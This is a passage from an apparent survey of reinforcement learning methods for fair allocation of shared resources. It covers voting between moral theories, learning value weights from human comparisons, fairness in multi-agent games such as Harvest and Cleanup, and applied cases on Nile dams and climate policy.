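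The researchers tested their agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit *X* people. In the simplest version, the agent can stand on a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so using the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −*X*. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so using the switch still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with *X* drawn between 1 and 10.

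Nash voting was insensitive to the stakes. The theory with the higher credence determined the agent's choice whether *X* was 2 or 10, because each theory had only one decision to influence and used its whole voting budget on it. When the agent faced two trolley problems in an episode and each theory had a single budget for both, the theories learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to *X*.

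A second version of the problem offered a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

With *X* at 10, the switch is nearly as good as the best action under both theories, but the Nash agent never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. A credence slightly above one half was enough for either theory's preferred action to win. The agent sometimes compromised when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they faced, because they were then less able to vote tactically. In the village example, a single Nash vote would likewise produce A or C, but never B.

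### Making the scales equally wide

The second method, variance voting, takes away the theories' freedom to vote tactically. The agent estimates the future choiceworthiness *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) that theory *i* assigns to each action *a* in situation *s*. It then takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ *Cᵢ* (*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *μᵢ*(*s*)) / *σᵢ*.

Here *μᵢ*(*s*) is the theory's average score for the actions in that situation, and *σᵢ* is the typical spread of its scores. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies *σᵢ* by 10, so the vote stays the same. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed this by multiplying the deontological scores by 10, which strongly affected an agent that maximised expected choiceworthiness but did not affect the variance-voting agent.

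The method can respond to stakes because the spread is an average over all the situations the agent encounters. If the agent rescaled each choice between two actions separately, the better action would always score 1 and the worse −1, however much was at stake. With the average, the utilitarian vote grows as *X* grows. The agent used the switch more readily when more people were in danger. In the second version, it chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

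In the village example, variance voting chooses C if the credence in the utilitarian theory is below about 0.29, B if it is between about 0.29 and 0.64, and A if it is higher. But the result can depend on an option that both theories rank last. Suppose the theories have equal credence and the agent can also waste all the water, for an outcome of (0, 0, 0). This option widens the spread of the utilitarian theory's scores much more than the other theory's, because its total is 0 and the other policies' totals are at least 15. That weakens the utilitarian theory's vote between the other policies, and the agent switches from B to C.

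Ecoffet and Lehman produced the same effect with a "doomsday" button, which scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. The agent never pressed the button, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from using the switch to doing nothing. The button did not affect Nash voting. Removing options that score lower than some alternative under every theory would solve both examples, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend this fix to more complex cases.

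They trace the difficulty to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that a voting system without randomness can't meet two conditions at once unless one fixed voter always decides. The first is that the system should never choose an action if every theory prefers another, and the second is that adding an option should not make the agent switch between two existing ones. Variance voting meets the first. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting meets only the second.

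Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, avoids the theorem but creates a worse risk. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends pressing a doomsday button, an agent that draws a new theory at every step has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps.

The trolley results show more about how the two methods behave than about how well they would work in practice. Each result comes from a single training run in a tiny world with hand-written scores, and training under Nash voting was often unstable. Both methods also assume that every theory can score every action, which rules out options that are on a par within a theory. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences for each theory from the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders, so voting between theories doesn't settle whose judgement counts.

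### Learning the weights from comparisons

When people disagree about the weights of shared values, the agent can learn from them directly. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, start with demonstrations by several experts and infer a separate reward function from each expert's behaviour. The agent then has to find out how to weight these rewards. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and repeats three steps:

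1. It trains for a while on the average weights under the current distribution.
2. It shows a person two courses of events, *i* and *j*, and asks which is better.
3. It raises the probability of weights that fit the answer and lowers the probability of the others.

The third step assumes that a person with weights **w** prefers *i* with probability

*e*^(**w**·**r**ᵢ) / (*e*^(**w**·**r**ᵢ) + *e*^(**w**·**r**ⱼ)),

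where **r**ᵢ and **r**ⱼ are the reward vectors of the two courses of events. The person usually picks the one with the higher weighted sum, and makes more mistakes when the sums are close.

Suppose the agent scores policies by total benefit plus *k* times equity, and considers *k* = 10 and *k* = 25 equally likely. Someone with *k* = 10 prefers A to C by 2 points, and someone with *k* = 25 prefers C to A by 2.5. If the person says C is better, the probability of *k* = 25 rises from 50% to 89%. Asking about A and B is less useful, because an answer of B would raise that probability to only 69%. The agent therefore looks for pairs where it will learn a lot about *k* whichever way the person answers.

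In the first test, six people were lost in a burning building and the agent had 75 steps to lead them out and fight the fire. It had a ready-made reward for fighting the fire and learned the value of rescue from 50 demonstrations. A program answered its questions, always preferring the outcome with more people rescued and, in a tie, more time spent on the fire. Peschl and colleagues compared the agent with an existing method that learns a single reward from comparisons:

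| Method | Comparisons | People rescued, out of 6 | Steps spent on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single learned reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The large difference in the number of questions overstates MORAL's advantage, because only MORAL had the demonstrations and could use the ready-made reward. Ten questions were enough for it to rescue everyone, though it then spent less time on the fire.

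A second test involved delivering packages, helping people and cleaning tiles without breaking vases. One set of demonstrations favoured helping and the other cleaning, but both avoided the vases. With 25 answers per run, the agent matched most of the priorities the researchers tried.

They also answered the agent's questions maliciously, always choosing the outcome with more broken vases, but the number of broken vases still fell. Both learned rewards discouraged breakage, and the weights couldn't be negative, so no answer could make the agent favor it. This protects a value that all the demonstrators share, but it can also exclude a value that none of them has. If every demonstrator came from villages 1 and 2 and ignored village 3, later questions could only adjust the balance between rewards that leave out village 3.

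MORAL also does not resolve disagreement about the final balance. Several experts can provide demonstrations, but Peschl and colleagues require a single expert to answer the comparisons, and that person decides which compromise the agent adopts.

### Learning the values of groups

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn separate weights for each group of like-minded people instead of looking for a single compromise. All groups share one reward vector, because the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit their answers, adjusts the reward vector and the weights to improve the fit, and repeats. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group and asks people about the behaviour these policies produce, because a reward vector that fits old examples may be wrong about situations that a new policy creates.

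The researchers tested it with two simulated societies. One had 15 members, who judged firefighters by professionalism and by proximity, which here means saving lives no matter what. The other had 28 members, who judged the simulated car described earlier by achievement, safety and comfort. The table shows how often the learned models agreed with members' answers to new comparisons, averaged over ten runs. The existing method also learns several objectives from comparisons but does not form groups itself, so the researchers added a grouping step to it.

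| Comparisons | New method | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, overall preference | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Firefighters, professionalism | 96.7% | 86.3% |
| Firefighters, proximity | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Car, overall preference | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Car, achievement | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Car, safety | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car, comfort | 74.8% | 64.9% |

The new method did better in every row, but its lead was large only for professionalism, safety and comfort. The firefighters' judges gave answers based on five different sets of weights, and the method found four or five groups among them. The car society had 14 sets of weights, and the method found four to six groups. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter task, only 47% of the groups' policies were exactly Pareto-optimal, though most of the others were close.

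All the people in these tests were simulated by programs that used weighted sums and shared a meaning for each value. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover such a society, but they don't show that real societies are like this.

Separate policies would suit cars, where each passenger can have a different one, but the villages must share a policy because the reservoir has one set of gates. If villages 1 and 2 want *k* = 10 and village 3 wants *k* = 25, the first two prefer A and the third prefers C. Averaging the three villages' weights gives *k* = 15, which selects B. Averaging over inhabitants, with 1,000, 900 and 100 people in the villages, gives 10.75, which selects A. The equity index also depended heavily on whether villages or people were counted.

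People may also answer tactically if they know how the agent will use their answers. Village 3 could claim to want *k* = 45, which would raise the average over villages to 21.7 and get it C. Variance voting avoids this problem with moral theories because the agent computes each theory's scores itself, but it can't observe a villager's real preferences. A council could instead negotiate over a portfolio of policies like those described earlier, where everyone would at least see the trade-offs in each choice.

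### Asking when a dilemma arises

All the methods so far reduce a person's priorities to weights or credences that stay the same in every situation. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a thesis chapter on energy sharing, one simulated resident wants low bills during the day but comfort at night. The chapter also argues that combining scores hides conflicts between values. The scores (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have the same average, so an agent that receives only the average can't detect that it is choosing between two values.

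The setting is a simulated neighbourhood that shares a limited supply of electricity, described in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023). In the smaller version, 20 households, five offices and a school draw on a local hydroelectric plant. An agent in each building observes 11 quantities, such as the hour, the energy available and the charge of its own battery, and then sets six amounts, including how much energy to use from the local grid, how much to take from the battery and how much to buy from the more polluting national grid. The buildings' hourly needs come from American consumption data, and there is usually too little local energy for everyone. In one of the study's rewards, the researchers set the trade-off themselves, with a weight of 0.8 on avoiding overconsumption and 0.2 on comfort.

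In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (2023), Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin let residents decide how agents balance four values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. Before deployment, five learners explore the possible actions. One gives the values equal weight, and each of the others gives one value a weight of 0.9. These weights only guide exploration, which gives the agent a varied set of actions to offer residents later.

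#### What counts as a dilemma

The researchers first tried calling a situation a dilemma whenever several actions were Pareto-optimal, but every situation then counted as a dilemma. For example, an action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest, so both can be Pareto-optimal.

The user therefore sets a threshold for each value, as a percentage of what the action would have scored with perfect rewards. A user can also accept alternative combinations, such as 60% for both sustainability and well-being, or 80% for sustainability and 50% for well-being. If at least one action meets the thresholds, the agent acts without asking. If none does, the situation is a dilemma.

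In the village example, policy B reaches 90% for total benefit, measured against A's 20 units, and 85% for equity. If a user demands at least 90% for total benefit and 80% for equity, B qualifies, so the agent never reports a conflict. If the user raises the equity threshold to 90%, no policy qualifies and the agent has to ask.

Low thresholds hide trade-offs, as an average does. When several actions qualify, the version in the thesis takes the one with the highest plain sum. With both thresholds at 70%, all three policies qualify, and the agent picks B over C because B's sum is 1.752 and C's is 1.750. The user would not know that the agent had made this choice or how close it was.

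#### Asking and reusing the answer

When the agent asks the user, it shows the current situation and the available actions, with their effects on each value. It leaves out dominated actions and near-duplicates. The user picks an action and sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the 11 observed quantities. These limits define a context, and if another dilemma falls within it, the agent repeats the chosen action without asking.

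The researchers had tried to group dilemmas automatically. Grouping those that the five learners classified identically produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, more than half of which occurred only once. A clustering algorithm also produced far too many groups. The researchers concluded that only the user can say which differences matter. For example, a user may not care about a one-minute difference in time but may change their mind if comfort drops from 50% to 49%.

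One author played the user in a test of 10,000 steps. The agent asked 42 questions, and the number of remaining dilemmas that no context covered fell sharply within the first 50 steps. Filtering reduced the choice from 45 actions to an average of four. In a separate test with 20 random sets of weights, every policy did almost perfectly on at least one value, but all scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on sustainability, which limits how sustainable an option a resident can choose.

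The figure of 42 questions also understates the user's work, because each question could require the user to choose an action and set 22 limits, for a total of up to 924 limits. Setting wide limits also makes it easy to get a low count. A user who accepted the full range for every quantity would answer only one question, and the agent would then repeat the same action in every later dilemma. The count doesn't show whether the user would have given the same answer in those dilemmas.

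### Should the agent ask, or should people decide in advance?

Deciding everything in advance requires people to imagine situations that may never occur. Asking as dilemmas arise limits the work to real cases, but the number of questions still varies greatly between methods. MORAL asked 25 questions, while each simulated member of the car society gave about 400 answers before the agent began asking for more. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) states that surveys need so much human supervision that they are hard to use on a large scale. Observing people's behaviour would spare them the questions, but a reward learned only from good behaviour may rank bad alternatives inaccurately, and an agent in a drought has to choose among bad alternatives.

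People's answers may also be inconsistent. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the intended priorities. Even with 30% random answers, though, its carefully chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. The agent's probabilities allow for occasional mistakes, but the energy agent takes each answer as final, and answers in two overlapping contexts can contradict each other.

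Some apparent inconsistencies are real changes of mind. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a commuter who prefers comfort to speed until an emergency. Their agent adjusts a single network to each new utility function, which need not be a weighted sum. This suits a commuter whose preferences affect only one car. But if a village could change the priorities for sharing the reservoir whenever it ran short of water, the other villages could not rely on any agreement.

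People can give different answers depending on when they are asked, even if their values don't change. In the laboratory experiment on coin tosses described earlier, many people switched from favouring fair chances to favouring fair results once they knew who had won. Similarly, a farmer who doesn't know which village will run dry has a reason to agree to a rule that protects whichever one does, but no longer has that reason once the rains have failed and the farmer's own tank is full. However, people deciding in advance may underestimate how hard a shortage is. The authority could agree the minimums and the order of priorities beforehand, and the agent would then ask only about cases that the agreement doesn't cover.

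Someone would still have to decide whom the agent asks. In the energy study, each agent consults its own user, but a household that chooses comfort over equity takes scarce energy from its neighbours, who have no say in that choice. This may be acceptable for a private battery, but for a reservoir it would be like letting village 1 decide how much water village 3 needs. At a minimum, when the agent asks about giving up some of village 3's water, it should ask village 3 too. Before the agent asks, the villages have to agree on a rule for combining their answers if they differ.

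## What happens when several learning agents draw on one resource?

When one agent controls the gates, people only have to agree on a rule and the agent can carry it out. Many shared resources have no single controller. For example, farmers pump the same groundwater from their own wells, and fishing boats work the same sea. If a separate learning agent runs each well, its values affect the outcome only through its own pumping, and how the water is divided also depends on what the other agents learn to do.

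Suppose each of the three villages has its own pump and its own agent. If all three pump moderately, each village gets 5 units a year. A village that pumps hard gets 2 more units but lowers the water level, so each of the other two gets 2 fewer. A selfish agent does better by pumping hard whatever the others do, so three selfish agents all pump hard and get 3 units each instead of 5. Researchers call this a social dilemma.

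Moral rules can solve the dilemma, but some do so less reliably than others. An agent that maximises the total always pumps moderately, because pumping hard would add 2 units and take away 4. Three such agents get (5, 5, 5). Three maximin agents, which try to raise the lowest outcome, may also reach (5, 5, 5), or they may get stuck at (3, 3, 3). That outcome is a Nash equilibrium because if one agent cut back alone, the result would be (1, 5, 5), which is worse by their rule. The worst-off village may therefore do better among agents that give it no special priority.

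Each learning agent treats the others as part of its environment, so that environment keeps changing as they learn. A policy that works well at first may fail once the other agents have adapted to it.

### Restraint in Harvest, unpaid work in Cleanup

Many experiments use two games, Harvest and Cleanup, in which agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch once the agents have eaten them all. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples in each patch, but an agent earns points right away by eating the last ones. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. Waste keeps building up, and an agent that leaves the apples to clean it earns no points for doing so. In many versions of both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent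 lose 50.

Rewarding every agent for the group's total can get the river cleaned, but often the same agents do all the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where attempts to clean failed half the time. When both agents were trained to maximise the total, one cleaned and the other was a free rider in all ten runs. The researchers then trained each agent to maximise a weighted *p*-mean of its own future rewards and its partner's. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs. The pair earned 0.31 points per step, up from 0.18, so the agents trained to maximise the total had evidently not learned the best way to do so.

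Wei and colleagues varied the two parts of this objective separately. Giving more weight to the partner's rewards increased cleaning, but equality fell sharply at the most extreme setting. Lowering *p* hardly changed the amount of cleaning, but the agents divided the work and the apples more equally. In Harvest, a preference for equality had much less effect. Selfish agents already scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality, but they stripped the map and earned 0.49 points per step. Agents with both preferences scored 0.96 for equality and earned 0.72 points per step, though this comparison used only one random seed.

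The same conflict between output and fair shares appears in larger groups. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents in Cleanup. The most productive group, whose members earned a bonus when the others did well, ate 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member got nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, whose members lost points for being ahead of or behind the others, ate about 12% fewer apples, but each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was 270, against 70 for the most productive group.

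Penalties for inequality can also backfire. In Harvest, an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is ahead. When Mohamed and colleagues let such agents see each other's true rewards, they either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and the group's total fell to −1,935 points.

### What does a higher α do?

Raising the parameter α moves a welfare function from the plain total (α = 0) through Nash welfare (α = 1) towards maximin.

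*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) uses these three cases to evaluate agents but does not train on them directly. Each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average. When a policy change would raise one but lower the other, the agent adjusts its policy to raise whichever is lower, in a direction chosen not to reduce the other. It therefore prioritizes the group's average when its own return is above that average, and its own return when it is below.

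They tested groups of four agents, some of which started closer to the apples than others. The table shows the Gini index of the agents' returns, averaged over four random seeds:

| What the agents pursue | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average return | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Their own return | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Their own return, with a penalty for inequality | 0.536 | **0.087** |
| Whichever is lower, when the two conflict | **0.223** | 0.093 |

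The new method had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum in both games. In Cleanup, its average return was about as high as that of agents trained to maximise the average. Agents penalised for inequality were slightly more equal in Harvest, but they collected few apples, so ranking the methods by the Gini index alone would again have put the wrong one first.

In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) make α part of the training objective. All agents maximise the same welfare function of everyone's expected returns. An agent's gains count for less the higher its expected return already is, and a higher α strengthens this effect. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each takes account of the changes already made. The researchers prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the shared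 objective and approaches Nash equilibria. Reaching a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee the best outcome, since the maximin villages stuck at (3, 3, 3) are at one too.

The experiments tested two new algorithms with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Harvest, a higher α generally made returns more equal, as measured by the Gini index, and the fair agents ate slightly more apples than agents trained to maximise the total. Agents that maximised the total perfectly would eat at least as many apples as any others, so the difference must come from imperfect learning or chance. In Cleanup, a higher α again made returns more equal, but the gain in apples was minimal, and an older method based on Nash welfare seemed to do better than either new algorithm.

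Training became unreliable above α = 1. At 1.5, one algorithm did not follow the trend towards equality in Harvest, and its apple count sometimes dropped sharply during training in Cleanup. Xu and colleagues explain that a high α makes learning depend almost entirely on the agents doing worst. If those agents explore badly or get stuck, everyone's updates become erratic. The results are also less precise than they look, because the shaded ranges on the learning curves show variation over short stretches of training, not between independent runs.

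### Five societies of berry pickers

In the pump example, maximin agents could leave the worst off with less than utilitarian agents did. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) reports a similar mismatch between principles and results in a simulation. The simulated agents move around a grid, gather and eat berries, and can throw berries to one another. Each agent can gather only one colour of berry, and some colours are more plentiful than others.

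The researchers trained a separate society for each of four principles, and a fifth that combines them. Egoists learn only from their own reward. In the other societies, an agent compares everyone's well-being before and after each of its actions:

- A utilitarian agent checks whether the total has risen.
- A maximin agent checks whether the lowest individual level has risen.
- An egalitarian agent adds up how far each individual is from the average, and checks whether this sum has fallen.
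- A combined agent makes all three checks and averages the verdicts.

The verdict records only whether things improved, got worse or stayed the same. Each agent adds the verdict to its own reward and learns from the total, so it remains partly self-interested.

The experiment ran for 1,000 episodes, each ending when all the agents had died or after 200 steps. The table gives the mean of each measure, with the best result in bold. The first three numeric columns are berry counts.

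| Society | Total | Richest agent | Poorest agent | Gini index | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 69.12 | 35.48 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | **42.90** | 1.96 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | **79.51** | 37.95 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 29.28 | **3.23** | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| Combined | 78.64 | 35.00 | 2.81 | **0.37** | **106.85** |

None of the three moral principles produced the best result on the measure it aims to improve. The maximin society had a higher total than the utilitarian one. The poorest agent had the most in the egalitarian society, while in the maximin society it had hardly more than in the egoist one. The combined society was slightly more equal than the egalitarian one and came first or second on every measure except the richest agent's berries.

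The maximin society may have gathered so many berries because it survived longer. Its episodes lasted about 6% longer than the utilitarian society's. The utilitarian society gathered slightly faster, at 0.767 berries per step compared with 0.749 for the maximin society (average total divided by average episode length). Helping the weakest agents may have helped the maximin society last longer, but the experiment did not test this.

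The form of the verdicts could also matter. A utilitarian agent gets the same bonus for raising the total by a little as for raising it by a lot, so it learns to make frequent improvements, which may not add up to the largest total. A maximin agent may get too little feedback, because most of its actions probably leave the poorest agent's position unchanged. The egalitarian sum changes with almost any change in anyone's position. Throwing a berry to a below-average agent can reduce the sum even if that agent is not the poorest, so the egalitarian agents may have had more chances to learn to share. The combined agents would have had this feedback too.

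Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary. They report means without any measure of variation, so the gap between Gini indices of 0.37 and 0.38 could easily be due to chance, and even the 3% gap between the maximin and utilitarian totals might be. The larger differences in wealth are harder to attribute to chance. Even in the egalitarian society, the richest agent's average wealth was nine times the poorest agent's.

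### Learning to give to the less able

If agents differ in ability, the designer can reward giving directly. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) does this in the Ethical Gathering Game, where two agents collect apples on a small grid and each needs 10 to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more able agent always gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out. Unlike in Harvest, apples keep growing however many the agents take, so the problem is survival.

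An agent earns 1 point for each apple it obtains, and loses 1 for each apple it donates and for each step it spends with fewer than 10 apples. The ethical reward adds 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the donation box has room, and subtracts 1 for taking an apple from the box without needing it. The designer has to find a weight on the ethical reward that makes ethical behaviour the best policy. Donating an apple loses the agent 1 point and earns it 0.7 times the weight, so the weight must be above 1.43 for a donation to increase the agent's immediate reward.

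The researchers find a sufficient weight by extending ethical embedding, the method described earlier for a single agent. They compute an ethical policy for each agent while holding the other's policy fixed, find the weight each agent needs, and use the larger of the two. Their guarantee holds only if each agent has an ethical policy that is best whatever the other does. The game meets this condition because a donation earns the same reward however the other agent behaves. Three maximin agents at the village pumps would not meet it, because each agent's best choice depends on what its neighbours do.

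After training, the researchers ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each size of box. The table shows the average number of apples at the end:

| Ethical reward | Less able agent | More able agent | Left in box | Both survive | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
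| Box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The smallest box was enough to save the less able agent, and the agents still held 43.0 apples between them. With larger boxes, the Gini index kept falling but both agents ended up with fewer apples, which is levelling down again. At the largest size they held only 27.0, because almost 15 apples sat unused in the box. The agents keep donating after both have enough because they get the ethical reward for putting an apple in the box, whether or not anyone needs it. The loss cannot exceed the capacity of the box, so it would matter less in a longer simulation.

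### When more pressure for fairness lowers demands

In all these games, agents affect each other by taking, giving or working. In the ultimatum game, an agent can also refuse an offer. A proposer offers to split a sum of 1 with a responder, who has set a minimum acceptable share. If the offer is at least that high, they split the sum as proposed. Otherwise both get nothing.

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had two Q-learning agents play this game repeatedly. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder could demand the same amounts. Each agent learned separate values for money and fairness, and combined them with weights of 1 − ω and ω. Both earned a fairness reward *r* whenever their payoffs were equal.

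Even with no weight on fairness, both agents chose 0.5 about 85% of the time. As that weight, ω, rose, proposers moved towards always offering 0.5. Responders demanded 0.5 slightly more often at first, then shifted to demanding only 0.3, and later went back to often demanding 0.5.

A short calculation helps explain the reversal. Once the proposer always intends to offer half, demanding 0.3 and demanding 0.5 lead to the same split, except when the proposer tries a low offer at random. If that offer is 0.3, accepting it is worth 0.3(1 − ω) to the responder. Refusing it leaves both agents with nothing, which counts as equal, so refusing is worth *r*ω. With *r* = 0.2, accepting is worth more at ω = 0.5 (0.15 against 0.10), and refusing is worth more at ω = 0.8 (0.16 against 0.06). If we ignore later rounds, the better choice switches from accepting to refusing at ω = 0.6. Later rounds probably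 matter more at low ω, because refusing a poor offer can teach the proposer to make a better one.

The responder's demands are therefore a poor guide to how fair the result is. At *r* = 0.2, the two agents got equal payoffs at both ω = 0.5 and ω = 0.8, although the responder usually demanded 0.3 in one case and 0.5 in the other. The fairness reward also has a flaw at ω = 1, where the responder earns the same reward for demanding 0.8, which leaves both players with nothing, as for accepting half.

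In another version, the proposer's only objective was money, while the responder's objectives were money and fairness. With little pressure for fairness, both settled on 0.3. As the pressure on the responder increased, both moved to 0.5. The proposer learned to offer half because the responder refused anything less.

### From grid worlds to a real commons

If the berry results hold up, this small simulation refutes the general claim that agents trained on a principle always do best when judged by it, and more realistic simulations cannot restore that claim. But the study cannot show how often exceptions occur in real fisheries or irrigation systems, or how large the effect would be. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that reinforcement learning is not yet mature enough to be a comprehensive model of human behaviour.

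Results also depend on details that a designer might consider minor. When Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only the area around it, the inequality penalty that had divided the work so well in Cleanup no longer sustained cooperation. Each agent estimated how well the others would do in future, and with a partial view these estimates misled it about who was ahead. In another test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others. They ate about as many apples as everyone else, so they got about twice the return, and none of the methods corrected for this.

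Most of these experiments also give every agent the same values, whereas the users of a real commons may each bring an agent with different aims. If only village 1's agent maximised the total and its neighbours were selfish, the outcome would be (1, 5, 5), and village 1 would have good reason to replace its agent. Fairness spread between agents in the ultimatum game because the responder could refuse an unfair split, but a village at the end of a canal cannot veto what the villages upstream take. Agents in Harvest and Cleanup can fine one another, but Wei and colleagues found that their altruistic agents tended not to punish free riders.

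## How do learned allocators behave in realistic settings?

Egypt is in much the same position on the Nile as the village at the end of the canal. Ethiopia has built the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam upstream to give more of its people electricity, and Egypt fears that the dam will reduce the flow to its own High Aswan Dam. Sudan, which lies between them, depends on the river for irrigation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) turns this dispute into a test for MORL algorithms.

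In their simulation, one agent controls four dams, one in Ethiopia, two in Sudan and one at Aswan in Egypt. Every month for 20 years, it decides what percentage of the stored water to release from each. Its four objectives are to limit irrigation shortages in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep the Aswan reservoir high enough to generate power, and produce hydropower in Ethiopia. The researchers wanted each algorithm to find a set of policies from which the countries could choose, so they did not pick a rule for combining the objectives in advance. Because two of the objectives concern Egypt, anyone who later weighted all four equally would give Egypt twice as much weight as Sudan or Ethiopia.

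They compared three MORL algorithms with EMODPS, a method that water engineers already use. EMODPS evolves a population of release rules by testing them in simulation and modifying the most successful. The table shows averages over five random seeds:

| Method | Hypervolume, compared with EMODPS | Policies found |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 |

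The specialised method easily outperformed the others. GPI-LS did find policies with widely differing trade-offs, while the other two concentrated on a narrow range. The range of trade-offs matters more to a negotiator than the hypervolume, because the only treaty that all three countries would sign may be among the policies an algorithm missed.

The comparison may have been unequal, though. The MORL algorithms trained for 200,000 monthly decisions, or about 830 runs of 20 years. EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations, which comes to 4.8 million monthly decisions if each one covers a full run. Osika and colleagues chose both limits by watching when the results stopped improving, so longer training might not have helped much. They think the MORL algorithms' main difficulties are exploration and scale.

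The benchmark also differs greatly from the real dispute, because no single authority controls dams in all three countries. Even if an agent found an excellent compromise, Ethiopia would still have to agree to release the water.

### Climate policy for twelve regions

In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) give each of 12 world regions its own agent. Their simulator, JUSTICE, combines models of the world economy and the climate and runs from 2015 to 2300. Each year, each agent chooses how much of its region's emissions to cut and how much of the region's income to invest.

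However, all 12 agents receive the same two rewards: the inverse of the global temperature rise and the world's total economic output. An agent therefore gains nothing by protecting its own region at the others' expense, and an extra dollar counts the same whichever region receives it. The researchers combined the two rewards in a weighted sum, trained agents with 100 different weightings, and kept the 22 policies that no other policy dominated.

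Of the three policies examined from the set of 22, the economic policy produces the highest output and the most warming. The climate policy produces the least warming, but its output is the lowest at first and recovers only after about 2150, as the climate stabilises. The compromise policy gives up some output in the near term and gains a great deal later, although warming still reaches about 3.5°C by 2300. People alive early in the simulation therefore do best under the economic policy, while much of the benefit of the other two goes to people born long afterwards.

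Biswas and colleagues calculated the Gini index of the regions' emissions, which was lowest (most equal) on average under the compromise. They suggest the climate policy is less equal because developing countries may have to limit emissions they need for growth, and the economic policy is less equal because rich, high-emitting countries probably emit even more.

This is weak evidence about who gains. Emissions are not a benefit in themselves, and a region that grows rich on clean energy would look deprived by this measure. The index also counts regions rather than people, which can reverse a ranking, as it did for the villages. Since neither reward depends on how output is divided, any equality under the compromise is a by-product. The researchers accept that a fair policy would need an explicit equity objective, based on factors such as each region's climate damage and the cost of its emission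 cuts.

The paper also compares the 22 policies with the single policy recommended by RICE50+, an established model that maximises one welfare function. The compromise policy does slightly better on both output and average temperature, and its emissions are more equal. But the RICE50+ policy was simulated with a simpler climate model, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the policies.

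JUSTICE is meant to inform climate negotiations, but Biswas and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They call the drastic early cuts in their simulation infeasible in practice. Real countries would also pursue their own interests, which the shared reward leaves out.

### Sorting complaints in New York

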